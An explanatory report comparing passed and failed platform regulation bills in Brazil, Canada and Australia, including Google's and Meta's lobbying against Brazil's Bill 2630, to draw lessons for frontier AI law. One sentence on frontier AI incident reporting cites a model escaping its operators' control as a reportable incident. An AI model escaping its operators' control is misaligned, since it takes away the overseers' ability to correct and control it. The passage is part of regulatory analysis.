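# What failed and passed national platform regulation bills predict for AI law

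## Which bills are being compared, and what counts as passing or failing?

Platform regulation is the body of law that governs large online services carrying content made by other people, such as social networks, search engines and messaging apps. For most of the internet's history, it dealt mainly with when companies were liable for their users' posts, and in most democracies they rarely were. Since about 2020, legislatures have tried to go much further. The European Union passed its Digital Services Act in 2022, and the United Kingdom passed its Online Safety Act in 2023. Elsewhere, the record is more mixed. Brazil's Congress worked for four years on a bill that never became law, a Canadian bill ran out of time, and Australia passed a law on payment for news but its government went years without formally applying it to any company.

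Legislatures are now writing laws for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of the companies affected are the same as in the platform fights, since Google and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) both build large AI models. The question here is which features of those fights recur when the regulated companies build AI. Answering it requires knowing what each platform bill contained and what happened to it.

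### What the laws cover

Intermediary liability rules determine when a platform is legally responsible for what its users post. A strict rule might make the company liable once somebody has complained about a post, while a lenient one protects the company until a court orders removal. Liability, content moderation and payment for content were among the main disputes over Brazil's Bill 2630, the "fake news bill", according to *The two deaths of the ‘Brazilian DSA’*, a Global Voices account by a lawyer who campaigned for the bill.

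A duty of care obliges a company to assess and reduce foreseeable harm across its whole service, whereas older rules told it to remove particular items. Australia's Parliament passed a recent example, the Digital Duty of Care Act, on 25 November 2026. According to Smalley (2026) in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, platforms must write a risk assessment every year and identify major design changes, such as endless scrolling, that create new harms. Users gain the right to opt out of algorithmic feeds.

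Many bills mix the two approaches. Canada's Bill C-63 of 2024, which contained the proposed Online Harms Act, covered seven kinds of harmful content, from the bullying of children to incitement to terrorism. The Government of Canada's *Proposed Bill to address Online Harms* lists three duties for platforms: to act responsibly, to give children special protection, and to block access to some kinds of content. The duty to block access applied to only two of the seven kinds: material that sexually victimises a child or revictimises a survivor, and intimate content shared without consent. For hatred or incitement, platforms would have had to reduce the risk of exposure but not to remove each item.

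Payment-for-news laws push platforms to pay publishers for journalism that appears on their services. Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 relies on designation, the formal decision that brings a named company under a law's obligations. According to the ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, the Treasurer makes that decision after considering whether the platform has a significant bargaining advantage over news businesses and whether it has already contributed significantly to the news industry, for instance through payment deals. Canada's Online News Act followed in 2023, and Meta responded by blocking news there, according to The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy*.

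Australia added a levy, the News Bargaining Incentive, in August 2026. It applies to corporate groups that run a significant social media or search service and earn more than A$250 million a year from digital advertising in Australia, according to the Australian Taxation Office's *News bargaining incentive*. The levy is 2.75% of that revenue, and a platform can offset it by signing agreements with at least eight news businesses, as Fahey explains in *Australia passes law to levy tech giants*.

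Age limits bar people below a certain age from holding accounts. Australia's limit took effect in December 2025. Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026, would make platforms without sufficient safeguards block under-16s, according to The Canadian Press' *QuickQuotes* (2026).

Frontier AI bills use different tools. They usually determine which models or developers to cover by the computing power used to train a model, the cost of training, or the developer's revenue. They commonly require a safety framework, which is the developer's written plan for finding and reducing severe risks from its models. Incident reporting rules require the developer to tell a public authority when something goes seriously wrong, such as the theft of a model or a model's escape from its operators' control. Under an audit requirement, an outsider checks whether the developer followed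 its plan. The harms these bills address include help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks, which can affect people who have never used the product.

A safety framework is similar in form to the "digital safety plan" in Canada's Bill C-34. A platform writes the plan, a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, reviews it, and approval exempts the platform from the age limit, as the Canadian policy blog MediaPolicy.ca describes in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Platform regulation has also begun to cover AI. The duty of care in C-34 extends to major AI chatbots, and Australia's extends to chatbots, games and apps. But these rules apply to services the public uses, so a model that a developer keeps in-house would seem to fall outside them. Australia's news levy does not apply to AI platforms, as AdNews noted in *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive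 tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026).

### From introduction to force

In Brazil, Canada and Australia, a bill must pass two chambers. A minister or member introduces it, the chamber debates its principle, members go through the detail (often in a committee that hears witnesses), and the chamber votes on the resulting text. The other chamber then repeats most of this, and both must agree on the same wording. The final step is signature, which in Canada and Australia is royal assent, a formality. In Brazil the president can veto all or part of a bill, and Congress can override the veto.

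The Australian government moved quickly on its levy, which commenced on 27 August 2026, two weeks after one bill in the package entered the House of Representatives. That bill distributes the levy's proceeds to news organisations. OPAX's parliamentary database page, *News Journalism Payments Bill 2026* (2026), dates the House's final vote to 19 August and the bill's arrival in the Senate to 20 August, and lists it as passed by 26 August. The Federal Register of Legislation dates another Act in the package, the *Treasury Laws Amendment (News Media Bargaining) (Consequential) Act 2026*, to 26 August. The levy applies from the 2025–26 financial year, which had ended in June for most Australian companies.

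Other bills have passed one chamber and are waiting for the other, so a headline that says a bill "passed" may refer to only one chamber. *The House of Commons is on its summer break* (Murray, Lord and Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Canada's House of Commons passed 24 bills in the sitting that ended in June 2026, but some of them had to wait until autumn for Senate debate. Brazil's Bill 2630 is the extreme case. The Senate approved it within two months of its introduction in May 2020, but the Chamber of Deputies never voted on the text.

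Most ways a bill can fail involve no vote against it. One is agenda control, the power to decide what a chamber votes on and when. In April 2023 Brazil's deputies held an urgency vote on Bill 2630, a procedure that sends a bill to the floor without the usual committee stages. On 2 May the bill came off the agenda. (Global Voices gives the date as 2 June, which appears to be a month late.) A year later the Speaker, Arthur Lira, said the bill would not move forward and announced a working group to draft a new one from scratch.

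A committee can also hold a bill for months, or send it back so altered that its sponsors lose interest. This risk is smaller where the government has a majority. MediaPolicy.ca expects Marc Miller, the Canadian minister in charge of C-34, to decide which opposition amendments are seriously considered.

A bill can also fail because the parliamentary session ends before it passes. In Canada, ending a session, known as prorogation, kills every government bill not yet passed, and Bill C-63 died this way on 6 January 2025. The Government of Canada attributes the bill's death to the "dissolution" of Parliament that January, but dissolution, which ends a whole parliament ahead of an election, didn't happen until March.

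A veto comes after both chambers have agreed on a bill. It matters in Brazil and in American states, where a governor can refuse to sign, but little in Canada or Australia.

After a law is signed, a court can still block it or a later parliament can repeal it. A French court blocked a social media ban for under-15s in August 2026, and according to MediaPolicy.ca, Canada's proposed age limit is open to a similar challenge on grounds of free expression. Australia's opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the Digital Duty of Care Act if his party wins the 2028 election, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026).

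A law often takes effect long after it is signed, because it may need detailed regulations, a working regulator or a designation before it binds anybody. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) argues that Bill C-34 leaves dozens of important points to future regulations and depends on a commission that does not yet exist. Geist, a Canadian law professor, quotes a Conservative MP who told the Commons that, by the government's own estimate, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to be in place and issuing rules. Both men oppose the bill, but neither disputes that the estimate is the government's. The age limit could start before the regulator is ready to grant exemptions from it.

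### Five kinds of outcome

Five descriptions capture the outcomes of these bills better than "passed" and "failed" because a bill's progress can end at many stages. A single law can fit more than one description.

Few if any of the platform bills discussed here passed intact, in roughly the form the government introduced them, though that is probably what most people imagine when they hear that a bill has passed.

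Far more often, a bill passes after concessions. Australia's 2021 code passed after late changes that favoured the platforms. The Digital Duty of Care Act also changed before it passed, but it became stricter. The government had no majority in the Senate, so it made a deal with the Greens, a minor party, to raise the maximum penalty from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue. The Senate then passed the bill by 36 votes to 23. The news levy also became stricter. Fahey traces its rate from 2.25% in an April draft to 2.5% and then 2.75%. The day before the levy was introduced, the government also made a concession to publishers. It restored a higher cap on the share of a platform's payment that could go to any one outlet, after the media companies Nine and News Corp objected to a lower one. A comparison of these bills therefore has to record who gained from each change as well as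 the change itself.

A law can also pass and never apply. An undated ACCC page reports that the Treasurer had designated no platform under the 2021 code, so no platform was bound by it. Yet Google and Facebook signed voluntary deals with publishers. A Treasury review in December 2022 counted more than 30 and judged them highly unlikely to have come about without the code. The review is a government department's assessment of a government law, but it shows why a law that never applied can't be assumed to have had no effect. Platforms could also avoid the code's obligations by withdrawing news, a gap that the levy closes, according to the Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament*.

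Other bills fail, but a successor bill later revives all or part of them. Canada's C-63 returned as C-34 about 17 months after it died. The new bill again centres on a duty of care and adds an age limit.

Finally, companies may still face regulation when a bill fails, because a court or regulator can act in its place. Brazil's Supreme Court widened platforms' liability for users' posts in June 2025, while Bill 2630 remained shelved.

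The overlap is clearest in the Australian code, which Parliament passed after concessions and ministers then applied to no company. A useful record of any law needs to include both what happened in Parliament and what ministers did afterwards.

### The bills and their status in December 2026

- Brazil, Bill 2630 (fake news bill): passed the Senate in 2020; shelved in the Chamber of Deputies since April 2024.
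- Brazil, Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent (child safety): signed into law in September 2025.
- Canada, Online News Act (payment for news): took effect in 2023.
- Canada, Bill C-63 (Online Harms Act): introduced on 26 February 2024; died on 6 January 2025.
- Canada, Bill C-34 (Safe Social Media Act): introduced on 10 June 2026; in committee in the House of Commons, with amendments due in the new year.
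- Australia, News Media Bargaining Code: passed on 25 February 2021; in effect since 2 March 2021.
- Australia, minimum age for social media: in effect since December 2025.
- Australia, News Bargaining Incentive (levy): in force since 27 August 2026.
- Australia, Digital Duty of Care Act: passed both houses on 25 November 2026.

Of the nine bills, six became law, two failed and one is pending. Nine is a small sample, and sorting the bills this way overstates both success and failure. It counts the bargaining code as a plain success and C-63 as a complete failure, although a good part of C-63 is back before a committee. The result also depends on when the bills are counted, since in the spring of 2025 Canada's attempt to regulate online harms appeared to have failed.

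## Why did Brazil's fake news bill fail?

Technology companies probably stopped Brazil's Bill 2630 in the final week before its planned vote, and many people who worked on the bill, for and against, say the companies defeated it. But its majority was already thin before the companies' campaign peaked, and nobody with the power to revive the bill afterwards did so. No roll call shows who defeated it, because deputies voted only on whether to fast-track it, in April 2022 and April 2023.

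### The first text and the first defeat

The Senate passed the bill on 30 June 2020 by 44 votes to 32, with two abstentions, according to Congresso em Foco, a news site that covers Brazil's Congress. The bill applied to social networks and messaging services with more than two million users, and much of it dealt with fake and automated accounts. It required platforms to ask an account holder for identity documents if they received a complaint about the account or suspected that software was running it (Falavigno and Kuhn, 2024, *O lobbying no PL das fake news*). It also required messaging apps to keep records that would let investigators trace widely forwarded messages. Digital rights groups objected that apps can't know in advance which messages will spread, so they would have to keep such records on almost everybody.

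Those groups then worked with Orlando Silva to neutralise the tracing rule. Silva was the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber, the member who drafts the text and negotiates changes to it. Access Now's *Settled Human Rights Standards as Building Blocks for Platform Accountability and Regulation* (2023), written with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, counts this as a success for civil society. By early 2022 the bill was mainly about transparency. Platforms would have had to disclose how many moderators they employed and what languages the moderators spoke, how far false posts had travelled before anyone acted, and how advertisers had targeted each advertisement. The bill would also have banned automated mass messaging.

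Two additions had more to do with winning votes and allies. One extended parliamentary immunity to social media, so that platforms could not moderate posts by deputies and senators. Poynter (2022), a journalism institute in the United States, reports that legislators added it to win their colleagues' support for the bill. A working group of deputies added the other in 2021, a requirement that platforms pay for journalism, modeled on Australia's bargaining code.

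The plan to make platforms pay for news won the support of Globo, Brazil's largest media group, which promoted the bill in its newspapers and on television. It also gave opponents an argument unrelated to free speech, that the bill would enrich Globo. The company was already a favourite target of President Jair Bolsonaro, and his son Flávio, a senator, told his Facebook followers that it would earn 230 million reais a year from the bill. That figure was a guess by a columnist, who had converted a reported payment to News Corp in Australia into reais, but the underlying complaint had some substance. Ajor, an association of digital news outlets, also opposed the bill, pointing out that the Australian deals were secret and that platforms had refused to negotiate with some small publishers.

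The clause gave Google more to lose as well. *How Big Tech Killed Brazil's "Fake News Bill"* (2025), an investigation by the Brazilian non-profit newsroom Agência Pública, quotes a lobbyist at another company who said that payment for journalism was "a matter of life or death" for Google. Another lobbyist recalled that Google had been milder than Meta until this bill, when it became the more aggressive of the two. Both spoke anonymously, but Google's conduct is consistent with what they said. For three days in 2022, its Brazilian homepage linked to a claim that the bill could force Google to fund fake news. Google also emailed small businesses that advertised with it, warning that they would find it harder to sell online. Facebook bought full-page newspaper advertisements saying that the bill should fight fake news and leave the neighbourhood diner alone.

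The first urgency vote, on 6 April 2022, failed even though Silva's side won 249 votes to 207, because urgency normally requires an absolute majority of the Chamber's 513 members, which is 257. Correio Braziliense's *Freio no PL das fake news* (2022) called the result a victory for Bolsonaro's government. Industry lobbyists had prepared for the bill to go further. Agência Pública found from the metadata of amendments filed that day that an employee of the Digital Citizenship Institute, which technology trade associations fund, had written at least 12 of them, which deputies presented as their own. These amendments would have delayed the law's start, cut the transparency duties and removed advertising providers' joint liability for misleading advertisements.

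Two weeks later the Chamber's Speaker, Arthur Lira, named payment for news as the biggest obstacle, according to Congresso em Foco's *Monetização de jornais é trava de PL das Fake News, diz Lira*. The payment clause had also secured the bill's richest ally.

### A stricter bill, and what its critics got right

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva beat Bolsonaro in the October 2022 election. On 8 January 2023, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the presidential palace and the Supreme Court, and a series of fatal school attacks followed. The new government held social media partly responsible for both and sent Orlando Silva, the bill's rapporteur, a much stricter draft that drew on German, British and EU rules.

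Article 19 of Brazil's existing internet law, the 2014 Marco Civil da Internet, made a platform liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it, with exceptions for copyright, intimate images and the sexual abuse of children. The 2023 bill would have made platforms liable for damage caused by posts they were paid to boost, according to The Brazilian Report. It also required services with more than ten million monthly users in Brazil to assess the risks their systems created, and it imposed a duty of care. The bill kept the provision on payment for news.

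Some of the most careful criticism came from groups that wanted regulation. Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported the bill's risk assessments but asked Congress to drop the duty of care. Article 11 required platforms to act against content connected with about 40 criminal offences in six laws, so moderators would have had to decide whether each element of a crime was present. The list carelessly took in every crime in Brazil's child protection statute, including a health worker's failure to correctly identify a newborn and its mother. The bill also lacked the EU Digital Services Act's provision that platforms have no general duty to monitor their users. It let an unnamed administrative authority suspend a whole service, a power that earlier drafts had reserved for a panel of judges.

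Congress could have fixed most of this by amendment. Under Article 11, the authorities would have judged a platform's overall efforts rather than isolated cases, which weakens the fear that a company would be punished over one post. The suspension power is harder to defend, particularly in a country where the governing party had just changed and might change again.

Fact-checkers also criticised the 2022 text. Cristina Tardáguila, founder of the fact-checking agency Lupa, told Poynter that no data anywhere showed such laws reducing misinformation. She also objected to the protection for politicians and to aid that seemed to go only to large media companies. The definition of a news outlet was so loose that extremist bloggers might have qualified for payment. About 50 civil society organisations asked the Chamber to remove the immunity clause, according to Conectas' *Fake news PL creates immunity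 for parliamentarians on the networks* (2022), and Access Now was still objecting to special protection for officials' speech a year later. The main coalition of Brazilian digital rights groups still backed the 2023 bill because it considered the bill better than no law.

### An urgency vote with fewer votes

On 25 April 2023, which Silva called the day the debate had advanced most, the Chamber approved urgency for the bill by 238 votes to 192. The 238 votes were 11 fewer than the bill had won in its defeat the year before, and 19 short of the usual threshold. Urgency passed because Lira invoked Article 154 of the Chamber's rules, which he read as letting him put three matters in each four-year legislature to a simple majority, as Medeiros (2023) describes in *Urgência no ataque à mentira*.

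Lula's coalition split on the vote to fast-track the bill. According to Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova urgência do PL das Fake News* (2023), the MDB and PSD, two large parties in the government, were divided because many of their deputies had voters who disliked the bill. Only Novo and Bolsonaro's Liberal Party told their members to vote no, and six of the Liberal Party's 99 deputies voted yes anyway.

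Party leaders first planned to vote on the bill the day after the urgency vote, Agência Pública reports, but they gave themselves another week and set the vote for 2 May. Lira told reporters that they needed the time to settle one or two open points, such as the regulator. The government wanted a new body to supervise platforms. Silva said that many party groups would resist any agency that the executive created or controlled, and by the end of the week he had removed the proposed body from the bill. The Evangelical caucus was among those who pushed hardest for this, according to Congresso em Foco's *PL das Fake News*. The bill still contained dozens of duties, and who would enforce them was undecided as the vote approached.

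### The companies' campaign

The companies had built their presence in Brasília well before that week. *How Big Tech Avoided Regulation in Brazil* (Spagnuolo, Dal Piva and colleagues, 2025) found 75 government-relations staff at 15 technology companies on LinkedIn, 19 of them at Meta. Two-thirds had worked in government, and the companies had hired about half of them between 2021 and 2023. Agência Pública counted 203 logged visits to the Chamber by technology lobbyists between February and June 2023. The most frequent visitor was the Digital Citizenship Institute employee who had drafted the 2022 amendments, with 255 entries since September 2021. These are minimum figures, because Brazil does not require lobbyists to register and the Senate refused to release its records.

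On the day of the urgency vote, company representatives had lunch with deputies from the business caucus, and TikTok's policy director asked them outright to reject urgency. Meta's head of public policy said it made no sense to rush a bill with so much new in it. YouTube posted a notice on its creator dashboard warning creators that the bill would harm them and asking them to speak out.

Meta had meanwhile approached the Evangelical caucus, one of the largest groups in Congress. According to Agência Pública, Meta's lobbyists and the founder of the Digital Citizenship Institute met two caucus members, Sóstenes Cavalcante and Pastor Eurico, in the week of 20 April. Cavalcante received a printed document warning that a duty to prevent illegal content could lead platforms to ban Bible verses. Its examples included Leviticus 20:13, which prescribes death for sex between men, and 1 Timothy 2:12,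 which requires women to be silent. Eli Borges, who led the caucus at the time, told Agência Pública that he then mobilised religious leaders across Brazil and that every deputy heard from them.

Who wrote the document is disputed. Agência Pública attributes it to Meta, and three anonymous sources inside the company confirmed that Meta's lobbyists had coordinated the approach to the caucus. SOMO, a Dutch research group that campaigns against corporate power, notes in *Brazil* that Câmara-e.net, a trade association representing Meta and other firms, claimed authorship. The claim about the Bible was mostly wrong, because Article 11 referred to existing crimes and did not make it an offence to quote scripture. The rest of the claim was a prediction that platforms facing large fines would remove lawful posts to be safe. Access Now shared this concern, though its examples were footage of police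 violence and war crimes.

Google's spending was the most visible. Between 27 April and 2 May it paid more than US$350,000 for advertisements in newspapers, on television and on social media, according to Agência Pública. About US$111,000 of this bought a full page in the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo, and a similar sum went to Meta, Google's main competitor in advertising. Some of the advertising broke the rules of the services that carried it. Researchers at NetLab, a group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, monitored the campaign as it happened. Their paper, *Unfair Play* (Santini, Mattos and colleagues, 2024), reports that nine Google advertisements, with up to 6.3 million impressions, ran on Meta's services without a political label until outsiders complained. Google also advertised on Spotify, which does not accept political advertising.

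On 1 May, a public holiday and the day before the planned vote, Google placed a link on its Brazilian homepage saying that the bill could increase confusion about what was true or false. The link led to the company's blog, which received almost two million visits in two days. Santini and colleagues also found that Google and Brasil Paralelo, a far-right video company, together received 98% of the traffic from paid search results about the bill. The government's consumer protection office threatened Google with a fine of one million reais an hour, and Google took the link down.

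These numbers measure how many people the campaign reached, and Santini and colleagues leave open whether it changed anyone's mind. A poll taken shortly beforehand found that about 78% of Brazilians favoured regulating platforms. FGV ECMI's *Big Tech positioning boosts favorable participation to the Fake News Bill* suggests that the homepage link also mobilised the bill's supporters on social media, although accounts on the right still produced about 73% of the interactions on Twitter.

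The "Censorship Scoreboard" run by Boletim da Liberdade, a libertarian news outlet, gives a rough measure of how deputies' positions shifted. On 26 April it listed 236 deputies for the bill and 193 against. Three days later it listed 223 for and 228 against, with 62 undecided. The count probably exaggerates the swing, because the outlet's owners opposed the bill and changed a deputy's entry only after the deputy had posted the new position publicly. The first figures are also nearly identical to the urgency vote, which suggests that the outlet started from that roll call. At face value, the bill lost a net 13 supporters and gained a net 35 opponents, so most of the net gain in opponents came from deputies who had not taken a side.

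On 2 May Silva asked Lira to take the bill off the agenda, saying he needed time to study new proposals from several parties. He also lacked the votes. Postponement kept the bill under consideration, whereas a rejection would have ended its progress under the Chamber's rules, according to Congresso em Foco. Lira left the decision to the party leaders. The Liberal Party opposed the delay because it expected to win the vote, and the left-wing alliance Psol-Rede opposed it because it wanted a law immediately.

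Telegram joined in a week later, telling all its users in Brazil on 9 May that the bill would end freedom of expression and that companies like Telegram might have to leave the country. Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered it to delete the message and send one he had dictated, and Telegram complied, according to The Brazilian Report. The bill was already off the agenda when Telegram sent its first message, so its threat to leave can't have caused the bill's removal.

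The companies deny doing anything improper. Google told Agência Pública that it regularly discusses policy with legislators, as many companies do, and that it reports those contacts in accordance with local law. It rejected NetLab's research for "methodological inconsistency", and the companies denied altering their systems to favour content against the bill. In 2022, Google and Meta had both said they wanted more debate on parts of the bill with unwanted consequences. The Digital Citizenship Institute, now called the Digital Council, said that everyone has the right to take part in the legislative process and that elected members decide what to do with the arguments they hear. Telegram did not respond.

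### Did the companies kill it?

Much of the testimony that the companies killed the bill comes from people with a reason to think so. Lobbyists who spoke to Agência Pública described a rivalry within the industry over who had killed it, and added that blocking legislation can earn a large bonus. Silva said the whole strategy came from the companies when he was explaining why he had lost his majority. Lira complained that the Chamber had given the companies eight days to do "the horror", but he had helped to arrange those eight days.

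Some claims also rest only on anonymous sources. One participant in the negotiations told Spagnuolo and colleagues that there had been "a very clear quid pro quo" involving the construction of data centres. No document or named witness supports this claim, so it should carry little weight. The evidence for the approach to the Evangelicals is much stronger, because Borges and Cavalcante spoke under their own names and the caucus's public opposition fits their accounts.

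The bill's oldest weakness was its lack of support from the governing coalition. President Bolsonaro opposed it in 2022, and his party would have fought it even without Google's help. President Lula supported it in 2023 but could not secure the votes of his own coalition. *Brazil fake news bill will face obstacles in Congress* (2023), a forecast from the end of May, predicted that the government would spend its limited political capital on other things. The bill did not return to the floor that year, even long after the advertisements had stopped.

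Distrust of a state regulator was the main reason Lira gave for the delay. The bill might have passed if the Chamber had voted on 26 April. An ordinary bill needs only more votes for than against, and the coalition that had just won the urgency vote by 46 was still together. But some of those deputies had agreed only to speed up the bill, not to vote for it, and the Senate would still have had to approve the Chamber's changes.

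Lira's control of the agenda first helped the bill and later hurt it. Without his reading of Article 154, the bill would have failed on 25 April. In May 2023 he filed a criminal complaint against representatives of Google and Telegram, but by April 2024 he had changed course. Elon Musk, the owner of X, was publicly accusing Moraes of censorship, and Lira said the bill could not win support because of its reputation. He took nearly two months to set up the promised working group. According to Global Voices, most of its 20 members belonged to the camp that opposed regulating social networks.

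The most plausible explanation is that these causes combined. A divided coalition left the bill with a narrow majority, and the dispute over the regulator gave opponents a week to try to erode it. The companies campaigned effectively that week, above all by giving undecided deputies a religious reason to vote no. The bill would have had a fair chance in the Chamber on 2 May without that campaign. It would probably have survived the campaign if its majority had been secure, since many of the same companies lobbied against Brazil's child-protection bill in 2025 and lost.

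### The Supreme Court acts instead

The official inquiries into the campaign produced no results. The Federal Police investigated Google and others for alleged abuse of economic power, and the competition authority opened a case on Google and Meta. Both closed their cases the following year, according to SOMO.

The campaign left the companies with new allies. Cavalcante said that Bolsonaro's party used to see the platforms as enemies that favoured the left, and that the platforms' lobbyists now come to the party whenever a bill threatens their interests. In April 2025 Meta's team in Brasília hosted Bolsonaro, who was by then facing charges of attempting a coup, and objected to several bills, including ones on children's safety and AI.

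The companies had less influence over the courts. The Supreme Court already had cases pending on Article 19 when the bill stalled, and some justices had hinted that they would act if Congress did not. In mid-2023 Google hired a former president, Michel Temer, who handled the debate at the court, according to Agência Pública. On 26 June 2025 the court ruled eight to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional. A platform can now be liable for most unlawful posts if it fails to act after a complaint, even without a court order. Liability for insults and other offences against a person's honour still requires a court order. The court presumes that platforms are liable for unlawful advertisements and boosted posts. It also imposed a duty of care for grave content such as terrorism, incitement to suicide and the sexual abuse of children. Under this duty, a platform is liable for systemic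 failure to remove such material, but not for missing a single post.

Much of this resembles the 2023 bill, including the liability for boosted posts and the duty of care that Access Now had asked Congress to drop. The court's list of grave content is shorter and clearer than the 40 offences in Article 11. But the court created no regulator, so enforcement depends largely on lawsuits, and it said its rules would apply only until Congress passed new ones. Google lost the protection of Article 19, but the court did not order platforms to pay for news, which Google's competitors said was the part of the bill it had feared most.

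## Why did Canada's Online Harms Act die, and what did its successor change?

Bill C-63 died on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament for reasons unrelated to internet regulation. The bill was more than ten months old, but the House of Commons had not yet voted on it even in principle. The government caused much of that delay by combining its rules for platforms with far more divisive changes to hate speech law, and it kept the two together until a month before prorogation.

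### Two projects in one bill

The Liberal government had begun with the two subjects apart. In June 2021 it introduced Bill C-36, which dealt with hate speech by individuals and put no duties on platforms. An election call killed that bill in August. Meanwhile the government was consulting on a separate plan for platforms, which Schuler, in *OpenMedia to CHPC*, describes as "heavily criticized". (OpenMedia is a Canadian digital rights group.)

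More consultation followed. Twelve experts held ten weekly workshops in 2022, and the heritage minister held 19 roundtables, including one with the technology industry, according to the Government of Canada. Talks with Indigenous groups ran until January 2023, and the bill appeared 13 months later.

C-63, which Justice Minister Arif Virani introduced in February 2024, had four parts. The first, the Online Harms Act, imposed a duty of care on platforms and created a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to enforce it. Another tightened the rules on reporting child sexual abuse material to the authorities. The other two parts revived much of C-36 and went further. One created a Criminal Code offence of committing any crime out of hatred, with a maximum sentence of life in prison, and let judges restrict people who seemed likely to commit a hate offence. The other changed the Canadian Human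 Rights Act to allow complaints about online hate speech. A tribunal could order the speaker to pay up to C$20,000 to a victim and up to C$50,000 to the government.

The platform rules put duties on a small number of large companies, while the hate-speech rules exposed ordinary users to prison or damages. But at second reading MPs vote on the principle of a bill as a whole, so anyone who wanted the child-safety rules had to accept the life sentences too. Public argument concentrated on the harshest provisions. Two days after the government introduced the bill, the law professor Michael Geist urged it to drop them. Geist (2024) wrote that by the autumn hardly anyone supported the bill as it stood. He was a leading opponent of those provisions, so his impression is a loose measure of opinion, but the minister's later retreat suggests he was roughly right.

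The Commons justice committee heard similar objections in a pre-study, a set of hearings on a bill's subject before the House formally sends the bill to committee. Lau (2025), in *Canada's Online Harms Bill is Dead (Again)*, describes broad agreement at the hearings on protecting children and very little on hate. Witnesses feared that the Human Rights Act changes would discourage speech at protests, and that platforms facing penalties would remove too much content. They also found the definition of hatred vague. Only one witness argued that leaving hate speech alone silences the people it targets.

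The combination also made C-63 easier to oppose. The Conservatives had their own narrower bill, C-412, which concentrated on children's safety and relied on the courts instead of a new regulator, so they could attack C-63 as censorship and "more bureaucracy" without appearing indifferent to children.

### A split with no time left

On 4 December 2024 Virani agreed to split the bill, so that the platform rules could go ahead without the Criminal Code and Human Rights Act changes. The House was by then passing very little. Since late September the Conservatives had kept it debating their demand for government documents about a green technology fund. They had raised the demand as a matter of privilege, meaning the rights of the House itself, and such debates take precedence over government bills. The Liberals had no majority and could not end the debate without another party's votes. Virani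 probably gave way when he did partly because the bill needed outside support, which its least popular parts made harder to get.

The House rose for Christmas within two weeks. Trudeau, who was losing the support of his own MPs, announced on 6 January that he would resign, and he prorogued Parliament until 24 March. C-63 died with the other pending government bills, including the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. When it returned, the House could have agreed to revive C-63 at the stage it had reached, but Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, called an election the day before MPs were due back.

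The bill died partly because of bad luck. The prorogation would have killed a well-designed bill at the same stage, and nobody in February 2024 could have known when it would come. But the government knew that it led a minority and that an election was due by the autumn of 2025, and it had already lost C-36 to an election call. It still took more than two and a half years to get from its first plan for platforms to the bill. It then spent nine months defending the full package, although critics had called in the first week for it to be split.

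Splitting the bill early would have helped, but a separate platform bill would probably also have died in January 2025, just at a later stage. The House worked more or less normally until late September 2024, so a bill on platforms alone might have reached committee before the blockage, and committees kept meeting during it. The bill would still have needed a final vote in the blocked House and then Senate approval. C-63 lost its support and much of its time because it combined the two subjects, but the minority government and the blocked House also contributed to its complete failure.

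Industry lobbying explains much less about C-63's failure than about the failure of Brazil's Bill 2630. The companies had their roundtable in 2022 and presumably made their case to officials in private, but they ran no public campaign on the scale of Google's against Bill 2630. They also had little need to attack C-63, since its most damaging controversies concerned provisions that put no duties on them. Some of the best-documented pressure came from users instead. According to Schuler, OpenMedia's supporters have sent the government almost 28,000 messages about online harms since 2021. Lau also quotes a letter to the chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in which the US congressman Jim Jordan called C-63 an "Orwellian thoughtcrime bill". The letter is evidence of hostility among American politicians, but not of what Alphabet asked of Canada.

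### The successors

Carney's government brought the two subjects back in separate bills. It introduced the first, the Combatting Hate Act (Bill C-9), in September 2025, and that bill has since become law. The Act revived the hate-crime offence, added a definition of hatred to the Criminal Code, and created other offences, such as blocking access to places of worship.

C-9 is an imperfect test of whether combining the subjects in one bill was the problem, because the government also left out the Human Rights Act complaints, which were among the most disputed parts of C-63. Its passage shows that Parliament would accept tougher criminal law on hate, but not that the whole discarded half of C-63 would have passed alone.

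The platform rules returned in June 2026 as Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The bill keeps the same seven kinds of harmful content and the plan for a Digital Safety Commission, and adds an age limit and duties on AI chatbots. The penalties are lower. The Commission could impose up to C$10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater, and courts could impose up to C$20 million or 5% for the most serious offences. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls this a significant reduction from the earlier proposal.

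### How Bill C-34 would work

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) covers any social media service with more users than a threshold that cabinet will set. Cabinet can also name a smaller service if it sees a significant risk of harmful content on it. As with designation in Australia, no platform has any duties until ministers act.

Covered platforms must take "adequate" measures to reduce users' exposure to the seven kinds of content. The Commission judges adequacy, taking into account how well the measures work, how large the service is and what the company can afford. Platforms do not have to search for harmful posts, and private messages are exempt. The two kinds of content that platforms must block are child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. They must make this content inaccessible within 24 hours of finding it or of a user flagging it, unless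 they dismiss the flag as frivolous or a duplicate.

Each platform must also send the Commission a digital safety plan that estimates the risk to users, lists countermeasures and explains how the company knows whether they work. The company must report how many complaints it received and how quickly it acted on them. It must also summarise any research it has done on harmful features of its own design, information that companies have preferred to keep private. The public can read the plan, except for trade secrets and other confidential business information.

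Cabinet decides separately, by regulation, which services the age limit applies to. Those services must verify or estimate users' ages to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. They must use effective methods and destroy the personal information they collect once the check is done.

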